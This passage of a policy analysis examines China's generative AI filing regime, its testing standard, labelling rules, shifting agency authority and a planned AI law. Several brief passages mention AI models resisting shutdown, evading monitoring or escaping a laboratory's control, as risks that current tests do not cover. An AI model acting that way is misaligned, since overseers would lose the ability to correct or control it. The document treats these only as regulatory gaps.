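| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions, with 1,000 drawn for checking by hand and 1,000 for software | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
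| Questions it should answer | A bank of 500, with 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of socialist values, including subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. That makes 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The 90% pass mark applies to the answers as a whole, so a model could fail every question about one kind of risk and still reach it, though an official who noticed would probably object.

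The bank of questions that the model should answer must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing to discuss anything political, and the company has to teach it to give acceptable answers. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and it should refresh its test questions every month.

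Only some of these numbers are formal requirements. The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix headed "for reference". But the standard's stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that wants quick approval has little reason to aim lower.

The company then applies through the Shanghai cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing. The interim measures do not divide the checking between the two offices or set a deadline for it. They let officials demand details of the training data, the rules human annotators followed and how the algorithm works. The standard is also meant to guide regulators and outside testers. It describes how to draw samples, inspect records and put the test questions to the model, so officials can repeat the company's tests without relying on its report.

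When the filing is complete, the CAC lists the service in a public notice. The company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. Under the standard, the company must also have staff monitor the service and must repeat its own safety assessment after any major model update.

### Filing as a licence in practice

The Chinese term for filing, 备案, means putting something on record. The interim measures distinguish filing from licensing. Article 17 covers assessments and filing, while Article 23 requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws. Article 17 does not explicitly give the CAC the power to reject a chatbot.

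A company that has to pass tests before it can launch is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence. Officials can hold up a launch by asking for more tests or not completing the filing, without formally refusing it. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the system a "de-facto licensing regime". Baidu, the search company, announced its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and had to wait until August, when the CAC cleared it along with ten other models. Part of that delay may have been because the rules were unfinished for most of those months.

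The number of filed services has grown greatly since then. *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, gives the total at the end of August 2026 and the number added in July and August. The June figure is the difference between the two. The October figures are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

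| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 11 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In an article for the party journal *Qiushi*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China republished on 1 December 2026, Zhuang Rongwen put the number of filed services at more than 1,300. Shanghai and Guangdong account for more than a third of them. Shanghai had 213 by 11 November (财联社, *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), and Guangdong had 266 by 24 November (第一财经, *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

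### Has filing held Chinese AI back?

The argument that it has is based mostly on what the rules require. Under the 2025 standard, a provider must sample every source of training data before and after collecting it, and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". A person must review every item of annotated data used for safety training. A large company can spread this work across many products, but a small one can't. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) describes the sampling and labelling procedures in China's generative AI standards as rigorous and traces them to the leadership's worry about content the party finds objectionable.

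Filing can also affect a service already on the market. In November 2026, 第一财经 reported that Apple had completed filing to extend Apple Intelligence in China to tablets and laptops, so adding new kinds of device apparently required another filing.

Better figures support the view that filing has not held Chinese models back. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report that counted more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier. The same report found 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields. According to MERICS, Chinese models dominate the rankings of open models, which anyone can download, and ByteDance's Doubao app has 168 million monthly users. In January 2026, MERICS attributed the limits on Chinese developers to American controls on chip exports.

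Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhuang claims more than 5 billion registered users for the filed services, which comes to about seven accounts for each of the 700 million people who use generative AI. China Daily quotes Shen Juncheng, an employee of the AI company MiniMax, praising the government's measures. But MiniMax helped draft the 2025 testing standard, and a Shen Juncheng is listed among its main authors. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business also helped write it. The companies' involvement may have kept the tests practical, but it may also have made them suit large companies better than new ones.

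The measures exempt research, so a laboratory can train and improve a model for months without filing anything. Delays therefore affect the launch of a service more than the quality of the model behind it, and strong models are little evidence of how burdensome filing is. Measuring the delays would require data on how long applicants wait and how many give up, but the CAC's notices count only the services that completed the process.

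Filing has not prevented a large and fast-growing market, and as of 2026 censorship does not appear to have stopped companies from building competitive chatbots. Filing probably delays some launches, and it limits what chatbots may say, which is one of its purposes. It is unclear how strictly companies follow the more demanding parts of the standard, and CSET doubts that regulators can fully enforce them while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

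### The labelling measures of 2025

The interim measures required providers to follow the labelling rules in the deep synthesis provisions, which called for a hidden mark on all output and a visible label on anything that might mislead. New labelling measures (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*) expanded this system from 1 September 2025. A national standard on how the labels should work, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day. China's market regulator and standards agency had issued it in February.

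The standard has separate rules for explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is one people can notice, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is information in the file itself, which software can read. The standard gives examples of explicit labels for different kinds of content and for chat windows.

The labelling measures also require more of the platforms where people share the content. A video site must check uploaded files for implicit labels and tell viewers when it finds one. The older watermark duty fell mainly on the company whose tool made the video, and a watermark that only that company could read was of little use to anyone else.

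The 2025 safety standard also requires testers to check before release that generated images and videos carry the right labels. Much less is known about enforcement after release. According to Zhuang's *Qiushi* article, officials removed 828 million pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against 170 million accounts in more than 60 CAC clean-up campaigns from 2021 to 2025, but the article has no separate figure for unlabelled AI content. More than a year after the labelling measures took effect, Zhuang still listed deepfakes and false information among the risks that large models were making worse, and described online violations in general as hard to detect, trace and prove.

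## Shared authority over AI policy and a wider range of risks, 2023 to December 2026

While the CAC was revising its generative AI rules in 2023, the commission above it apparently got a new chair. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cited three unnamed officials who said Xi had appointed Cai Qi, his chief of staff, to head the commission. One of them, in Beijing, said Cai had taken over in the first half of 2023. Cai still answers to Xi and keeps him informed of the commission's decisions.

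The closest thing to official evidence that Cai had become the commission's chair comes from a national conference on cybersecurity and informatization, held in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2023. Reports of the April 2018 conference had named the commission's chair and vice-chairs. Xinhua's report of the 2023 conference, on a China Daily site, listed Cai's posts on the Politburo Standing Committee and in the party secretariat, but none on the commission. Cai gave a speech, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang conveyed an instruction from Xi, although the South China Morning Post reported that Cai read it out. All this is consistent with Cai having become chair, but he could have spoken as a senior colleague of Xi's without having replaced him.

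The party usually discloses such appointments by printing officials' titles in its statements after meetings, but it does not appear to have done so for Cai by December 2026. Later writers treat the change as fact but add little evidence. *Analysis of Cai Qi’s Taking Over as the Head* (Tzou 2024), a Taiwanese academic's assessment, starts from the newspaper's report, and Sheehan's 2026 guide to China's AI bureaucracy gives no source. Cai's standing has risen, though. *Uncle Cai’s growing empire* (Polk 2026) reports that he recently also became president of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials.

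The change of chair is dated only to the first half of 2023, when the draft rules on generative AI came out and the CAC approved the final version, so outsiders cannot tell who chaired the commission at either point. A second Beijing source told the South China Morning Post that most of the commission's work is spreading the party's messages online. If so, AI may take up little of its time.

### The agencies that gained a share of AI policy

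According to Sheehan, the NDRC has the task of coordinating AI policy, though this has not been made public. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group but could not confirm it, and does not know how well the coordination works.

Public documents offer some support for the view that the NDRC coordinates other agencies on AI. The NDRC is listed second, after the CAC, on the 2023 interim measures and on two 2026 documents about companion chatbots and AI agents. It did not sign the 2025 labelling measures, which the CAC issued with MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Signing second shows that the NDRC matters, but not that it coordinates the others. Its lead role in "AI plus", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy, is easier to establish because the government made it public.

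The NDRC also has powerful backers. He Lifeng, who ran it until 2022, is now a vice-premier and heads the office of the party's financial and economic commission. Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee with Cai, oversees the NDRC for the State Council. A dispute between the NDRC and the CAC could therefore become one between Cai and Ding.

If Sheehan is right about the NDRC, the leadership chose a state planning agency to coordinate AI policy, although the party already had a commission for coordinating ministries on digital matters. This is evidence against the commission directing AI policy as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the commission's role in AI safety or online content, because the NDRC may be coordinating mainly policy on AI development.

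The CAC lost some authority over data in 2023, when the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to put data to more economic use. The CAC had led on data until then and had emphasized restricting it. Sheehan notes that the new agency's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. The CAC still has its statutory powers over data security and personal information.

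On 26 November 2026 the data administration published draft opinions on data for AI. Xinhua's report, which Legal Daily carried as *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026), describes twelve measures. They would apply property rights in data to AI, encourage companies to pay for the data they use, and clarify who is liable when data is transferred. They also cover the lawful use of data in training, which the CAC's interim measures already regulate, so an AI developer may soon have to follow two agencies' policies on the same dataset.

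The party also revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its office, much as the CAC serves the cyberspace commission. Sheehan names Ding as chair of the science commission, which seems to have taken little authority from the CAC. Its office advises the leadership on the direction of science, funds large projects and looks for ways around foreign controls on technology. The ministry signed the interim measures in 2023 but not the 2026 documents on companions and agents. It had also promoted ethics reviews for AI research, but Sheehan says MIIT took the lead in turning these into a regulation.

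The Foreign Ministry led China's delegation to talks with the United States in 2024. After the ministry, the official delegation list named the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs commission. The foreign affairs commission attended under its party name, but the cyberspace commission was represented only through the CAC.

### New rules on companions, agents and other risks

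For most of its time as an AI regulator, the CAC focused mainly on content security, meaning keeping online and AI-generated content within the party's political limits. Sheehan says this focus widened in about 2024. Since then the CAC and the bodies under it have also worked on psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, programs that carry out a user's tasks with some independence.

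| Document | Issued by | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT | 2025 | Guidance, used to plan standards |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | October 2025 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI ethics review measures (trial) | Ten departments | 2 April 2026 | In force since 2 April 2026 |
| Companion-service measures | CAC and four state agencies | 10 April 2026 | Binding rules, in force since 15 July 2026 |
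| Opinions on AI agents | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance |

Framework 2.0 departs furthest from content security. TC260 and CNCERT, the national cyber emergency response team, wrote it as a long catalogue of risks, and Sheehan finds that it focuses significantly on extreme risks such as humans losing control of AI. The framework does not bind companies, but TC260 is using it to plan new technical standards, many of them from a new working group on AI safety. The CAC's filing procedure depends on such standards.

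The risks listed in the 2025 testing standard do not include loss of control, so a company could meet the standard in full without checking whether its model resists shutdown or evades monitoring.

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, monitoring and assessing risks, and strengthening safety supervision. The article sets no specific duties for developers and does not assign the work to any agency. The CAC has a reasonable claim to this work because the same law puts it in charge of coordinating cybersecurity.

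The measures on companion services have much more immediate effect. They cover AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists requirements on content, safety assessments, addiction prevention, and extra protection for minors and older users. A chatbot could break these rules by making a teenager dependent on it, even if its content is politically harmless.

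On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China alone published draft measures for any AI service that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people. It took comments for about a month, then issued the final version with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator. The final version covers only services whose emotional interaction is continuing, so a customer-service bot that merely sounds sympathetic is probably exempt. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the measures as in force.

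Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that regulators now deal with the effects of human-like AI on people's minds, behaviour and relationships, as well as with algorithm performance and content compliance. They place the companion measures alongside the new ethics reviews, MIIT's standards for humanoid robots and a CAC draft on virtual humans. Their reading, as Han Kun lawyers who advise companies on complying with the rules, supports Sheehan's on psychological harm. It offers no evidence on loss of control, which remains a subject for frameworks and standards.

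The opinions on agents are harder to classify. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the three agencies wanted both to carry out the "AI plus" programme and to keep the growth of agents orderly. The NDRC runs that programme, but the CAC signed the opinions first, and a CAC official answered the press's questions about them. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates that exchange. The opinions guide agencies and companies but lack the force of the companion measures.

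The government's office for reviewing foreign investment took the most forceful action on agents that spring. Just over two weeks before the opinions appeared, it blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing regards agents as strategically sensitive. The office belongs to the NDRC, so the CAC does not control every power the state can use against an AI company.

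### What Xi and Zhuang have said about AI risks

Xi put AI safety on the Politburo's agenda at a study session on 25 April 2025. According to the official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, he called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for faster work on laws, standards and ethical guidelines. He also wanted systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. But most of the speech was about catching up in chips, software and basic research, and he did not say which agency should build the safety systems.

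The speech gave political backing to the wider agenda but probably did not start it, since Sheehan says the CAC's interests had begun to broaden about a year earlier. The Framework 2.0 and the companion measures came after the speech and fit its general direction, but the speech did not address emotional dependence on chatbots.

A second session, on 28 November 2025, was about governing the "online ecosystem", which is closer to the CAC's traditional work. Xi called for unified leadership by the party centre and told platforms to spread "positive energy". In its introduction to *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, the research centre CSET concludes that Xi seems to see AI more as a tool for controlling the internet than as a threat to that control. The session may have given CAC officials good reason to keep working on content.

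Zhuang tried to cover both concerns in the *Qiushi* article of December 2026, which is on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Zhuang wrote that governance now extends beyond information to data, algorithms, large models and agents, and beyond content to conduct and the actors behind it. The article lists technology getting out of control among the growing risks but does not develop the point, and its examples are familiar online problems such as deepfakes, poisoned data and criminals using agents. An article on the online ecosystem was unlikely to discuss advanced models at length, but it shows that the CAC's director still presents AI safety as part of running the internet.

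### The contest over an AI law

China still had no national AI law in November 2026, although the State Council had announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. That same year, a group of scholars published their own proposal, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discusses. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, and the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 made a similar commitment.

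By the summer the NDRC was also speaking publicly about the AI law. China Central Television's *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026) summarised its plans, which included speeding up work on the law and setting up a system of "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response". Xi had asked for almost exactly these three systems in April 2025. The NDRC was publicly taking on a safety task that the CAC could just as easily have claimed.

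In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, separately called for a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, a supervision platform to monitor them and give early warning, and faster work on specific AI laws. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen worried about political rumours, spying and data leaks, and about AI making it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Chen's article appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes, which suggests at least that the two agencies are on good terms. The report does not say who Chen thought should run the platform, but Chen's own ministry would be an obvious candidate because it already takes part in testing AI for cyber risks.

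The NDRC went further on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives no deadline or enforcing agency for the law. At the same press conference, Wang pointed to several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called on countries to cooperate on safety standards and risk warnings, according to 人民财讯's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026).

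Officials have been promising progress on this law for more than three years, so another promise to speed up deserves some scepticism, though it is notable who made it. Four weeks later, Zhuang's article listed the CAC's priorities for legislation as a law against online violence and a revision of the general rules on internet services. It did not mention an AI law. The article was about something else, so the CAC may simply have left the subject to others. But the CAC had not publicly claimed the law as its own, while the NDRC was talking about it regularly.

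### Who should regulate the most advanced models?

The CAC's best argument for authority over AI policy is that it already does much of the work. It has a working filing procedure, which provincial offices help run. TC260 can turn a newly recognised risk into a technical test, and CNCERT has experience with cyber incidents. An agency starting from nothing would need years to build all this. Sheehan recommends the CAC and its subordinate bodies as the best Chinese partners for American officials seeking to discuss compulsory testing of advanced models.

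The CAC built its system to stop harmful content from reaching the public, but some of the worst risks of an advanced model do not depend on a public release. A model still in development could help an employee attack a computer network, or escape the laboratory's control, before the CAC's procedure began. Adding loss of control to the test questions would not fix that. The CAC would need authority over development and internal use, which the interim measures do not give it.

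The CAC's political priorities are another difficulty. Sheehan describes the agency as focused on the party, ideology and domestic affairs, with little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. Its staff may take loss of control over AI seriously but still spend most of their time on content, because their superiors ask about it most often.

The NDRC is better placed to make agencies work together. It also helps plan the country's computing infrastructure, which would be useful if the law covered the training of very large models, since a regulator would first have to know who has enough computing power to train one. However, the NDRC's main job is to promote economic growth, and it is responsible for spreading AI through every industry, so it has a reason not to delay a promising model.

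It also lacks a testing organisation of its own. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad and did not test models itself. Sheehan was told that the association is under the NDRC. Several of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an academy under MIIT, and some have checked whether models could help users make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these tests were.

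MIIT also has a claim to authority over AI policy. Its academy can test models, it led the work on ethics reviews, and it said in the summer of 2026 that it would strengthen the monitoring of computing power. But like the NDRC, it exists largely to help industry grow.

On balance, the CAC is still the strongest candidate to lead on testing, at least for models that companies offer to the public. The arguments for the NDRC support having it coordinate the policy and the law, which it could do while the CAC kept the tests. Neither agency has shown that it can supervise a dangerous model inside a laboratory. If the AI law covers such models, the government will probably have to combine the CAC's testing system with the computing expertise of the NDRC and MIIT, and decide which agency can order a company to stop.
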